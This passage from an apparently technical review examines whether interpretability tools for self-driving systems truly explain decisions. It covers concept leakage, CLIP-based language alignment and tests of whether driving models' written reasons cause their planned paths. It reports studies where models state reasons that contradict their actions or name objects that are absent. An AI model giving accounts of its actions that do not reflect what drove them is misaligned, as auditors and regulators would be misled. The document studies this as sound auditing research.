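The network recognised a left turn correctly, but its "left" score influenced the steering no more than the other two scores did. Everything passed through the concepts, as Kenny and colleagues promise, but a person could learn almost nothing from the name of the active concept about what had determined the steering.

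Rountree and colleagues did not test Motional's planner, which has a different list of concepts and a different task. Their standard, that an absent concept should have no effect, is also debatable, because the absence of a red light is a good reason to drive on. An auditor who accepts such reasons should be less alarmed by the 33%, but should still want the absent concepts on the display, because a list of only the high scores would leave out most of the explanation.

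Their own design, CCW-Net, represents each concept as a vector whose length gives the concept's presence and whose direction gives its form, such as how sharp a turn is. An absent concept's vector has a length close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the output. The training also penalises effects from absent concepts, present concepts that don't add up to the right output, and effects that depend on combinations of concepts. With these penalties, the concepts present carried 89.8% of the effect in the game and 94.5% in the aircraft. Without the penalties, the figures were 87.5% and 88.1%, so most of the improvement came from the architecture.

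### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score is a number with many decimal places, and training can use them. Suppose the network gives "approaching stopped vehicle" a score of 0.801 on dry roads and 0.804 on wet ones. A dashboard shows 80% both times, but the reward layer can learn to brake earlier at 0.804. The wet road has entered the decision under another concept's name. Researchers call this concept leakage. Formally, it occurs when

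I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where Cᵢ is the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the network's representation of it, Y is the correct output and I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. A score can also leak information about another concept.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", because the team helps it predict "male". Leakage like this doesn't lower accuracy, which makes it hard to detect.

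Leakage is possible in CW-Net. In the preprint's equations, the reward layer receives the raw scores before they are converted to percentages. With the usual conversion, raw scores of −5 and −8 become 0.7% and 0.03%. A driver would see "under 1%" for both, but the reward layer would receive quite different numbers. CW-Net also reproduced the original planner's driving to within 1% even though its concept labels were wrong so often, which is a little suspicious. This may be innocent, because the planner itself might treat an empty stretch of road like a scene with a stopped vehicle. The label would then be wrong about the road but correctly explain the driving. Leakage would produce the same figures, though.

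*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests that could help settle this. The first shuffles the concept labels across the training examples and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the input, so a model that remains accurate must be leaking information through the concept layer in some other way. The second replaces the model's concept scores with the true values. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on something beyond those values. A label-free model, which uses no hand-labelled concepts, leaked strongly. For CW-Net, the engineer would shuffle the scenario labels and retrain the two new layers. If they still copied the planner to within 1%, the names would explain very little of the driving.

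A low leakage score doesn't by itself show that a system decides through its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as how much more their concept scores revealed about the answer than the true concepts did. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth, ECBM, scored 0.0017. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its predictions don't depend on extra information in the concept scores. An auditor has to check what the decision layer is connected to before interpreting the score.

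### Concepts missing from the list

No list of concepts covers everything that matters on a road. If a strict bottleneck has no concept for a police officer waving traffic through a red light, the officer can't properly influence the decision. Engineers can add concepts, but only those they have thought of.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is therefore useful. He trained models to recognise bird species using a reduced list of 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid with 500 extra unnamed units identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as good.

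Correcting the concepts in hybrids of this kind often doesn't change the answer, because the unnamed units already determine it. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by adding a penalty for mistakes the model makes when all its concepts are set to their true values, and correcting the concepts then improved the answers. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs in the hybrid with the penalty were also among the strict model's top five. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the strict model.

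This is a good reply to the claim that leakage always ruins a concept model, but it is less reassuring for a car. When 500 unnamed units feed into the decision, the list of concepts no longer limits what can make the car brake, and an investigator can't learn what caused one particular stop from the average usefulness of corrections. An auditor's main worry is that leakage encourages shortcuts, and Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't try to refute this, arguing that all neural networks have the same problem. A maker that needs unnamed units could at least replay recorded drives with those units held at their average and count how many decisions change, since the named concepts can't account for those decisions.

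The choice of concepts also matters. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ways of choosing them for simple control tasks and games, then corrected some concept scores while the program ran. Choosing concepts for their relevance to the decision gave 40% more reward than the alternatives in pole-balancing and 87% more in a grid world, but only 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in Boxing. Nobody knows where driving would fall in that range. A long list of scenario types does not guarantee that correcting one of them will help.

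### The price in labels and performance

A person or program has to label every concept in the training data, which for CW-Net meant 130 million examples. Rountree and colleagues' experiments suggest that a maker could manage with far fewer labels if they were correct. When only 10% of the data had concept labels, the share of the effect carried by the concepts present fell from 97.3% to 93.3% in the aircraft task and rose slightly in the racing game, both within the normal variation between runs. When the researchers made 10% of the labels wrong, the share fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in the aircraft task and from 75.3% to 61.8% in the game. The accuracy of the concept scores hardly changed, so a maker that checked only accuracy would have missed the drop.

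Driving experiments don't consistently support the other common objection, that a bottleneck makes the system perform worse. Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, scored camera frames against 643 short descriptions of traffic scenes and used the scores to predict steering and the distance to the car ahead. They compared this with three sets of ordinary image features, using the same type of network for the later layers. On mostly highway recordings, the concept model predicted distance better, with an average error of 0.97 compared with 3.79 to 7.95 for the others, but steering worse, with an error of 0.7 compared with 0.03 to 0.06. On city recordings, it beat two of the three on both tasks.

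However, it was hardly a bottleneck. Its 643 scores outnumber the 512 values in two of the three feature sets it was supposed to simplify. The later layers also received the car's past speed, steering and following distance directly, so they could have made good predictions without using the concepts.

CW-Net avoids much of the usual loss of performance by keeping a trained planner and replacing only its last layer. Rountree and colleagues found that CCW-Net, which links concepts to actions more tightly, can be less exact. In the racing game, its error in reproducing the expert's actions was about 28 times CW-Net's (0.0419 against 0.0015), although both cars got round the track. In the aircraft task, the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.125 and 0.122. A maker that reports no loss of performance should also publish the result it gets with shuffled labels, because a concept layer that leaks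 enough information will match the original planner too.

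## Tying visual features to words

An engineer can use a concept bottleneck to check for a mattress on the road only if someone included mattresses in its list of concepts and labelled examples of them. A language-aligned representation is meant to remove that limit. Training places visual features close to the text features of matching descriptions, so an engineer can later write a new phrase and measure how well a scene fits it.

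### Images and text in one space

Most of this work builds on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. One network, the image encoder, turns an image into a vector u, and another, the text encoder, turns a text into a vector v with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1, so multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

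Training takes N image-text pairs at a time and computes the similarity sᵢⱼ of every image i with every text j. It then adjusts both encoders to reduce the contrastive loss:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The loss is low when every image is more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and every text is more similar to its own image than to the other images. The temperature τ sets how much a given difference in similarity affects the loss. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong texts.

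This training teaches only the distinctions that the batch requires. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a batch containing "a dog on the grass" will hardly ever contain "a dog not on the grass". The words "dog" and "grass" are therefore enough to find the right image, and training does little to make the encoders learn more.

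### From similarity to confidence

Suppose an engineer cuts a figure out of a camera frame and offers CLIP two words. The similarity is 0.30 for "pedestrian" and 0.25 for "cyclist". The usual way to turn these into a confidence is the same formula as in the loss:

confidence in "pedestrian" = exp(0.30/τ) / (exp(0.30/τ) + exp(0.25/τ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.05/τ))

- at τ = 0.01: 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵) = 99%
- at τ = 0.1: 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁵) = 62%

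The image, the words and the network are the same in both cases. Radford and colleagues let training adjust the temperature but stopped it from falling below 0.01, because training otherwise became unstable. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) reports that all the CLIP models it covers ended up at exactly 0.01. The 99% therefore depends on that limit and does not show how often the model is right.

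The list of words matters as much. If the engineer adds "person on an electric scooter" and it scores 0.33, the confidence in "pedestrian" drops from 99% to 5%. The method also has no built-in "none of these" answer. An empty road that scores 0.15 for "pedestrian" and 0.10 for "cyclist" still gives 99% confidence in "pedestrian", because the confidence depends only on the gap between the scores.

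When Radford and colleagues had CLIP sort photographs of faces using a list that included crime-related and animal labels, it put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine into one of those categories. Adding the label "child" reduced the figure to 4.3%. Because the result depends on which labels are in the list, an engineer should keep the raw similarities and use labelled driving frames to set any threshold.

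### Searching a fleet's recordings

To make recordings searchable, the engineer computes and stores one vector per clip. Searching for a new phrase then takes one pass through the text encoder and a lookup of the nearest vectors. After the missed red light, the engineer could search for "red traffic light above a wet street at dusk" to collect similar scenes for testing and retraining. Unless the vectors come from the driving network itself, the search reflects what the recordings show, but not how that network interpreted them.

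Chen, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), from Uber AV Labs and Purdue University, tested this kind of search in *TraVEL* on 1,715 eight-second clips. Given a detailed description of one clip, the best general-purpose model ranked that clip first only 2.4% of the time. Their own model, tuned on driving, managed 10.1%, and it placed the right clip in the top ten 39.8% of the time. This is a harsh measure, because other clips may fit the description too. Searches for short phrases are closer to what an engineer would do. The table shows average precision for the larger of the two models they tuned, where 100% would mean that every matching clip came before every other clip:

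| Phrase | Before tuning | Tuned on captions | Tuned on captions and the car's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain stopped | 21.8% | 82.0% | 89.4% |
| Turn left | 14.4% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| Slow down gently | 32.3% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Left lane change | 7.6% | 19.3% | 22.5% |
| Slightly move right in the lane | 7.7% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

The untuned model grouped clips by how they looked. Two daytime clips had a similarity of 0.420, although the car was speeding up through a left turn in one and slowing into a right turn in the other. A daytime and a night-time clip of the same left turn had a similarity of only 0.123. Rewarding the model for placing clips with similar paths close together lowered the first pair's similarity to 0.094 and raised the second pair's to 0.462. But an investigator looking for near misses during lane changes would still have to go through many clips that don't show one.

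Advocates of language alignment also expect it to cover objects that nobody planned for. Radford and colleagues argue that natural language can express a much wider set of visual concepts than a fixed list of classes. An engineer can search for the mattress without any labelled examples, but somebody still has to think of the word. Radford and colleagues concede that CLIP can only choose among the concepts it is offered, and that many visual concepts are hard to specify in text. A car that runs such queries while driving needs its list of words in advance, which brings back much of the problem with fixed concept lists.

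### Borrowing names from a language model

Text can also help name the features a sparse autoencoder finds. If a feature's direction lies in a space shared with text, an engineer can compare it with several thousand phrases and see which come closest.

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) reuse names that already exist. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on the text activations of several language models and published labels for the entries. Kravets and colleagues feed image patches to such a language model through a small trainable projector, which turns each patch into a vector e. They train the projector to reduce two errors at once:

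loss = error in the generated text + ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

The added term is small when the text dictionary can rebuild the patch, so it pushes the projector to express images through entries that already have names. Another language model judged whether at least one of the three strongest entries described something visible in the image. With the added term, at least one did about three times as often as without it. The test is lenient, since an image passes even if two of the three names are wrong.

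The names also allow edits by phrase. Kravets and colleagues took 100 everyday photographs and subtracted the direction for an object from the patches where it appeared, or added the direction for a different object. They then asked the model to describe the picture:

| Edit | Clean success | Success, but with invented details | Failure | Failure without the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an object | 47 | 49 | 4 | 88 |
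| Replace an object | 59 | 28 | 13 | 97 |

The method also works for ideas with no fixed appearance. Adding "danger" to a picture of a dog changed the model's answer about whether the dog was safe to approach. But when the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there. An engineer who removes "parked van" from a street scene therefore can't assume that the network will treat the space as empty. The edits changed the model's description of a picture, not a planned path, so they aren't yet evidence that an engineer could correct a car's driving by adding or removing a phrase.

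A name is useful for driving only if it is attached to the right place. With DINOv2, a vision network trained on images alone, the patch that responded most to a named object lay inside that object's bounding box 92.7% of the time. CLIP, which was also trained on text, did worst, at 20.1%. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training, which rewards matching the whole image to the whole text but not recording where things are. CLIP did better with larger language models, but never as well as DINOv2.

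Rare concepts are a further weakness, because the text dictionary can only supply names it contains. Kravets and colleagues warn that such concepts may activate broader, less precise entries. An overturned lorry, for example, might be labelled "truck", which is correct but omits that it has overturned.

### Hint-AD: captions tied to the driving model

Researchers have also tied words to the features that a driving model itself uses. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "aligned" captions, which draw on the driving model's intermediate outputs, from "declarative" captions, which come from a language model without access to what the driving model computed and so only justify the car's behaviour. Later work still relies on this distinction.

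They froze a trained driving model and passed its internal vectors to a language model. These vectors represented the bird's-eye view, the detected objects with their past and predicted movement, and the planned path. During training, the language model also had to answer questions about what the driving model had computed, such as how many cars it had detected or where it planned to go. Ding and colleagues then measured how far the text was from the outputs of UniAD, one of their two driving models:

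| Average disagreement (lower is better) | Aligned | Declarative |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects of each type | 2.36 | 5.82 |
| Position of an object | 1.22 | 10.01 |
| Speed of an object | 0.51 | 1.98 |
| The car's planned position two seconds ahead | 2.98 | 10.12 |

Comparing the text with the driving model's outputs, rather than with the true scene, is right for an audit. If the tracker missed a cyclist, the caption should leave the cyclist out. But the language model was also trained on human descriptions of the same scenes, which would include the cyclist and so encourage it to mention things the tracker missed. The aligned text was also imprecise. If the distances are in metres, it misplaced the car's own plan by nearly the width of a lane.

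The captions could not affect how the car drove because the driving model stayed frozen. On a fast desktop graphics card, UniAD took 0.27 seconds per frame, and the caption took another 0.62 seconds.

### ALN-P3: text during training only

Ma, Yaman and colleagues (2025), from Bosch and Purdue University, let the language side change the driving model in *ALN-P3*. They started from VAD, the other driving model used for Hint-AD, and added one loss for each stage:

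- **Perception.** A projection Φ turns the vector q of each detected object into a text-like vector. The loss ‖Φ(q) − T(caption)‖² pulls it towards the CLIP text vector T of a correct description of that object.
- **Prediction.** A contrastive loss like CLIP's makes each road user's predicted path match the language model's output about that road user better than its output about the others.
- **Planning.** The loss −cos(z_plan, z_text) pulls a vector for the car's own planned path towards a vector for the language model's answer to a question about the plan.

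The makers can drop all of this after training, so the driving part runs as fast as before.

On nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, 0.16% of the planned paths led to a collision, compared with 0.22% for VAD. Ma and colleagues call this a 27% improvement, which is six paths in 10,000 in this open-loop test. They trained VAD further to achieve it, and do not report results for the same extra training without the three losses. They also list Hint-AD at 0.41%. Hint-AD does not change its planner's weights, so it should score the same as that planner, which is 0.22% for VAD or 0.31% for UniAD. Evidently, something in the set-up can shift this measure by more than the gain they report.

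Accuracy on questions about the scene also rose, from 50.5% with Hint-AD to 52.9%, and a score for how closely explanations match human wording rose from 22.4 to 28.6. Matching wording is a weak test of an explanation. In one of the paper's examples of success, the model's explanation for the car's steady speed is that traffic is flowing freely, while the human explanation mentions a green light.

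The perception loss is the most useful of the three for an auditor. If the maker keeps the projection Φ, an engineer could compare any object's vector with any phrase, and so query the features the car uses to drive. Ma and colleagues did not test such queries.

### A language model as the teacher

In *BEVLM*, Monninger, Xie and colleagues (2026) at Mercedes-Benz and the University of California, Irvine, passed the bird's-eye grid to a frozen language model and asked it questions such as what the safe action would be. They passed the error in its answers back through the language model to adjust the encoder that builds the grid. They also kept training the encoder to detect objects, to protect the geometry. They then trained UniAD on top of the finished encoder, without the language model.

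They tested the result in a closed loop on NeuroNCAP, a set of simulated near-crashes that gives 5 points for avoiding the collision and fewer the harder the impact:

| Training added to object detection | Score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.38 | 56% |
| Questions through a frozen language model | 3.05 | 47% |
| The same questions through an untrained network | 1.75 | 73% |
| Matching CLIP text vectors of the answers | 2.07 | 67% |

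The untrained network got the same questions and made the driving worse, so the extra labels alone can't explain the gain. The CLIP result raises doubts about ALN-P3, whose perception loss also pulls features towards CLIP text vectors. But the scores varied by more than a point between the 50 simulated runs. If the runs were independent, the gain from 2.38 to 3.05 is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real, while the drop to 2.07 is about 1.2 and could be chance. With the encoder moved to VAD, the score rose from 3.24 to 3.42, which could also be chance.

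BEVLM also gives an idea of how much geometric information is kept when visual features are translated into words. The larger language model correctly identified whether a type of object was present 95.3% of the time, compared with 92.8% for UniAD's own detector and 88.7% for a linear probe. The detector was better for traffic cones, though, at 99.0% against 94.0%. When a smaller language model estimated distances from the same grid, it was off by 7.05 metres on average. That error is too large for planning, so language can only supplement the geometric outputs.

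Other successors connect the two sides more tightly. *GridDriver* (2026) uses one language model both to plan the path and to explain it from bird's-eye features, and the system has driven on public roads. *BeLLA* (2025) compresses the whole grid into a single vector before passing it to the language model, which presumably makes it hard to keep the exact positions of a dozen road users.

### Which words can people share with the network?

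Ding and colleagues see natural language as a user-friendly way to find out why a car acts as it does. An engineer, a safety driver and a regulator could then use the same words for what the car perceives. This only works if the network treats the words as people do, which it doesn't for some of the words that matter most on the road.

Negation is the clearest case. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tested CLIP models on four-option multiple-choice questions. Most scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing, the best result was 39%, and newer models were no better. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7% of the captions used in training contain a negation.

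Sammani and colleagues tested CLIP on 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier. Its first result fitted the whole query 44.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on 12 million examples raised this to 53.1%, and steering the text encoder towards a "negation" direction raised it to 54.3%. Yet a linear probe on the text encoder could tell negated captions from ordinary ones with at least 99% accuracy, so the encoder does represent negation, but this has little effect on the similarity between text and image. *HANCLIP* (2026) also improves results only slightly, raising the share of correct first results from 43.75% to 46.29% with its best model. For now, an engineer who wants crossings without pedestrians is better off searching for each separately and removing the pedestrian results from the crossing results.

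CLIP's caption vectors also capture spatial relations poorly. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) changed one relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and the caption's CLIP vector hardly moved (similarity 0.992). A probe on that vector recovered only 19% as much about the relation as a simple count of the caption's words, compared with 94% for colours. Almost all the information was present at the word itself, but it disappeared when the encoder condensed the caption into one vector. When Garg and Shani swapped the two objects, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat", a probe could tell the versions apart only 57% of the time. "Cyclist in front of van" and "van in front of cyclist" would probably get nearly the same results.

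Models also handle numbers unreliably. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) lists numerical reasoning among the known weaknesses of CLIP's text encoder. Ding and colleagues found that language models asked to count objects tended to repeat certain answers, such as 10 and 20.

More data may not be enough to fix this. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that no shared space of CLIP's kind can correctly handle any two of these at once: basic image content, which attribute belongs to which object, spatial relations, and negation. The paper proposes keeping the similarities between individual image patches and words instead of reducing the image and the text to one vector each. The proof therefore doesn't rule out systems such as BEVLM, which pass many vectors to a language model.

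### What a regulator would learn from a match

Tying visual features to words appeals to regulators because they could question a system in plain language instead of reading its activations. Ma and colleagues describe their system's reasoning as "coherent, interpretable, and semantically grounded" across perception, prediction and planning.

But a close match between an object's vector and the word "cyclist", like a successful probe, doesn't show that the planner uses the information. Suppose the vector has 256 entries, the projection into text uses the first 100, and the planner uses the other 156. The alignment loss could be zero and every query could return the right word even if those 100 entries didn't affect the path, so a regulator could see "cyclist" on the screen while the car drove towards one.

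The driving gains in BEVLM suggest that learning from a language model improved the features, but they don't show that the planner brakes because something in those features means "blocked lane".

### Testing a "language-aligned" system

An auditor should first ask what the maker claims. A search tool needs to pass only the first four steps, but it needs to pass all seven if the maker says that the words explain what the car does.

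1. **Find where the alignment is.** The maker should show which vectors match text, whether the planner uses those same vectors, and whether the projection still exists in the version on the road. If the words come from a separate model that looks at the same camera images, they say nothing about the driving network.
2. **Fix the settings in advance.** This covers the phrases, the list of alternatives, the temperature and the threshold. The auditor then adds synonyms and irrelevant words to the list and counts how many answers change.
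3. **Query every hazard the car is meant to handle.** As with dictionary entries, the auditor needs the rates of misses and false alarms, here next to those of the ordinary detector and of a linear probe on the same features. Some of the hazards should be ones that the training descriptions never mentioned.
4. **Use pairs that differ in one respect.** Examples are a crossing with and without pedestrians, one child and three children, a car signalling left and right, and a cyclist ahead of a van and behind it. With equal numbers of both, guessing scores 50%.
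5. **Check the geometry.** The region that responds to a phrase should lie on the object. Detection and distance estimates should be as accurate as they were before the alignment, especially for small and distant objects.
6. **Change the feature that a phrase picks out.** If lowering "cyclist" in the driving network doesn't change the path near a cyclist, the word doesn't explain the driving. The usual controls for an edited feature apply, and the auditor should also try changing the feature for an unrelated phrase.
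7. **Retrain without the language.** A second version should get the same data and the same amount of extra training, but no text, and the maker should train both versions from several starting points. Only a difference larger than the variation between those runs counts as a benefit of the alignment.

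## Checking the reasons a driving model writes down

Language alignment gives engineers words for what a network's features contain. A vision-language-action model also writes a reason for what the car is about to do, such as "slowing for the cyclist". Anyone can read this reason without access to the activations, so people may well rely on it more than on any other explanation. Whether that reliance is justified depends on how the written reason is connected to the path the model plans.

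### From images to a sentence and a path

NVIDIA's researchers describe one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). In most of their tests it received images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion. It works in four steps:

1. An image encoder turns the pictures into tokens, and a language model computes and stores features for each token.
2. The language model writes the reason one token at a time and stores features for these tokens too.
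3. A separate path decoder starts from random values for the car's acceleration and turning at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart.
4. The decoder refines these values in five to ten passes, reading the stored features each time, until they describe a path.

The whole sequence takes 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, and writing a reason of 40 tokens takes up 70 of them.

The decoder takes in features from the images, the past motion and the sentence, so training can give the sentence any amount of influence, including none. In the dusk frame, the cyclist's image features could produce the words "slowing for the cyclist" and, separately, a slower path. The path might instead be slower only because the car was already braking. In both cases the sentence would be true of the scene, but the car would have slowed without it.

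*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes two driving models whose planned paths contradicted their written reasoning. Both models received the car's velocity as numbers in their text input. With the car stopped at a red light, both correctly wrote that it had to wait, but when the researchers added a sideways offset to the velocity numbers, both models planned a swerve.

The training data don't connect a driving model's written reasons to its computations either. NVIDIA collected 700,000 video segments of human driving, with reasons written by people or by models such as GPT-5. Both could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the driver's decision, which prevents explanations based on later events. But training on these reasons teaches the driving model to write what an onlooker would say about a human driver.

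### What NVIDIA claims for the reasoning

NVIDIA's researchers want the reasoning to improve the driving as well as explain it. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six paths proposed by Alpamayo-R1 was off by 0.868 metres on average, compared with 0.994 for a model trained on the same scenes without reasons. In 75 difficult closed-loop simulations, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of cases instead of 17%. Its rate of close encounters was 3% instead of 4%, which the researchers report as a 25% reduction, but each figure has an uncertainty of two to three percentage points.

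These gains suggest that training on reasons helps, but they don't show that the written reasons help while the car is driving. Learning to write reasons may improve the image features that the decoder uses with or without a written reason, as learning from a language model seems to have done in BEVLM.

The researchers also found that the model's written reasons and its path could contradict each other, and used reinforcement learning to reduce this. A program worked out the manoeuvre from the text and from the path, and gave a reward of 1 if both speed and steering matched and 0 otherwise. When the researchers rewarded only the quality of the reasons, the quality score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the score for how well the reasons matched the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding the reward for matching raised the matching score to 0.85.

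The figure of 0.85 comes from a version with 0.5 billion parameters. The public Alpamayo-R1 has 10 billion. It was trained without reinforcement learning, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, an October 2026 study by Gabriel Manalu and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, was trained with reinforcement learning.

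NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes the newest model in the family, which has 34 billion parameters. Its training data include about 3.7 million written reasons. NVIDIA advertises "inspectable decisions" and offers the reasons for use in safety validation. The outside tests described here all used earlier models.

### Does the named object exist?

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5, using a simulator that reconstructs real drives. Annotators judged each text without using the path and rejected 50 texts. In 43 of these, the images didn't support a claim in the text. For example, one text cited a vehicle directly ahead that was in the next lane. Seven of the rejected texts proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and six were illogical. Some had two of these faults.

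Texts about keeping the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but texts about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving. One annotator labelled most of the pairs alone.

Some models invent objects much more often than others. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used simulated scenes with exactly one important object. With a pedestrian in the car's lane, Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned things that weren't there in 17% to 19% of its texts, depending on the distance. ORION, a model that answers three rounds of questions before planning, did so in 50% to 72%. When ORION mentioned a red light less than 10 metres away, it got the colour right only 54% of the time, compared with 87% for Alpamayo 1.5. ORION's training data, unlike Alpamayo's, came from this simulator, so the comparison should have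 favoured ORION.

### Does the path match the stated action?

Yu and colleagues found that the path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre for 26 of the 100 reliable texts. Manalu and colleagues report a much worse result for the same model. They took texts that said the car would move left or right and checked which side the path ended on. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 cases, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, which is about what chance would produce.

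Part of the difference comes from the choice of texts. Yu and colleagues excluded unreliable texts and included manoeuvres such as following the car ahead, which are easier to carry out as stated. The line from which sideways movement is measured probably matters more. Manalu and colleagues looked at how far left or right the path ended, which can mislead on a bend. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the text is "nudge left" to avoid a trash bin, and the path ends 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. But the road bends right, and the car moves from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which matches the text. The endpoint also doesn't show a nudge that finishes before the path does.

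The figure of 71 in 155 therefore probably makes the model look worse than it is. The model may still have a real problem, because bends in both directions should partly cancel out and leave a gap between the typical endpoints for "left" and "right", but these were only a centimetre apart. A third model, AutoVLA, passed the same test in 187 of 202 cases. Its left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions, where the endpoint is a good guide to direction.

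Timing can also create mismatches. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, Alpamayo 1.5's text and speed agreed only 13% of the time at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car. The approaching car had braked early and was already crawling, while the text still said to slow down. The text described the current action poorly, but the mismatch was not dangerous.

### Does changing the text change the path?

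A match doesn't show whether the sentence influenced the path, so Manalu and colleagues edited each model's own text, fed it back and measured how far the path moved on average. They subtracted the movement produced by a paraphrase to remove the effect of rewording alone. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

They tested ORION on 799 scenes from one set of recordings. The table shows those results next to the other models' results on 349 scenes from NVIDIA's recordings, all in metres:

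| Change | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.005 | 0.219 | 0.667 | 0.178 |
| Replace it with meaningless tokens | 0.098 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.194 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.475 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| Rewrite the decision | 0.639 | 0.483 | 0.261 | −0.018 |
| Negate the decision | 0.600 | 0.101 | 0.037 | 0.107 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 2.41 |

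AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing the text than to most changes in its meaning, whereas Alpamayo 1.5 reacted more to a false decision in the text than to losing it. The false decision moved Alpamayo's path up to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, but deleting the text moved the path barely more than a paraphrase did. In most scenes, then, the model didn't need the original sentence, presumably because the images and past motion already led to nearly the same path. An investigator who reads "slowing for the cyclist" therefore can't conclude that the car would have kept its speed without those words.

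Nguyen and colleagues call the text of Alpamayo 1.5 "strongly causal", while Manalu and colleagues conclude that words and driving are weakly coupled, but their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. On an empty simulated road, Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead, and the distance planned for the next two seconds fell by 0.39 metres, which is about as small as the effects in the table. When they inserted the text at every step of a closed-loop run, the car was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Manalu and colleagues tested single plans, where the effects of text can't accumulate, and compared those effects with that of losing the cameras altogether, which is about the largest change possible.

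The scenes also differed. An empty road does not contradict the text as a real obstacle would, and the simulated images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably weakened their influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effects they found as upper bounds.

The two studies agree about ORION, whose planned path depends on its text but not on what the text means. Nguyen and colleagues found a text that shortened the path by 0.437 metres on average. With the words in random order, the effect was 0.429 metres, and with the word "depicts" repeated, it was 0.846 metres.

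### Does removing the named object change both?

If a model writes "slowing for the cyclist" and the cyclist is the real reason, erasing the cyclist from the images should change both the text and the path. Manalu and colleagues erased the named object from every camera image that showed it, then ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA.

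None of the new texts still treated the erased object as present. This looks better than the 43 unsupported texts Yu and colleagues found, but the test left out invented objects, because only an object in the picture can be erased. The new path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written "nudge right" because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote "nudge left" because of another vehicle, yet the path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

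In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) instead added objects, using an image generator to insert a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 street scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 reacted appropriately in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its path in 15.4%. It reacted in both, with the hazard as the stated reason, in only 4.6%, or about three scenes. The models were not trained on generated images, and Google's Gemini both drew the hazards and judged the reactions, so the low rates are weak evidence of how the models handle real hazards. The results do show that a model can react in one without reacting in the other.

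### Why agreement doesn't prove that the words matter

An explanation is consistent if the scene, the words and the path agree, and faithful if it names what caused the decision. Suppose one network writes a description of the road and a second, unconnected network plans the path. If both work perfectly, the words and the path will always agree, so the system would get a perfect score on a consistency test even though editing the words would never change the path.

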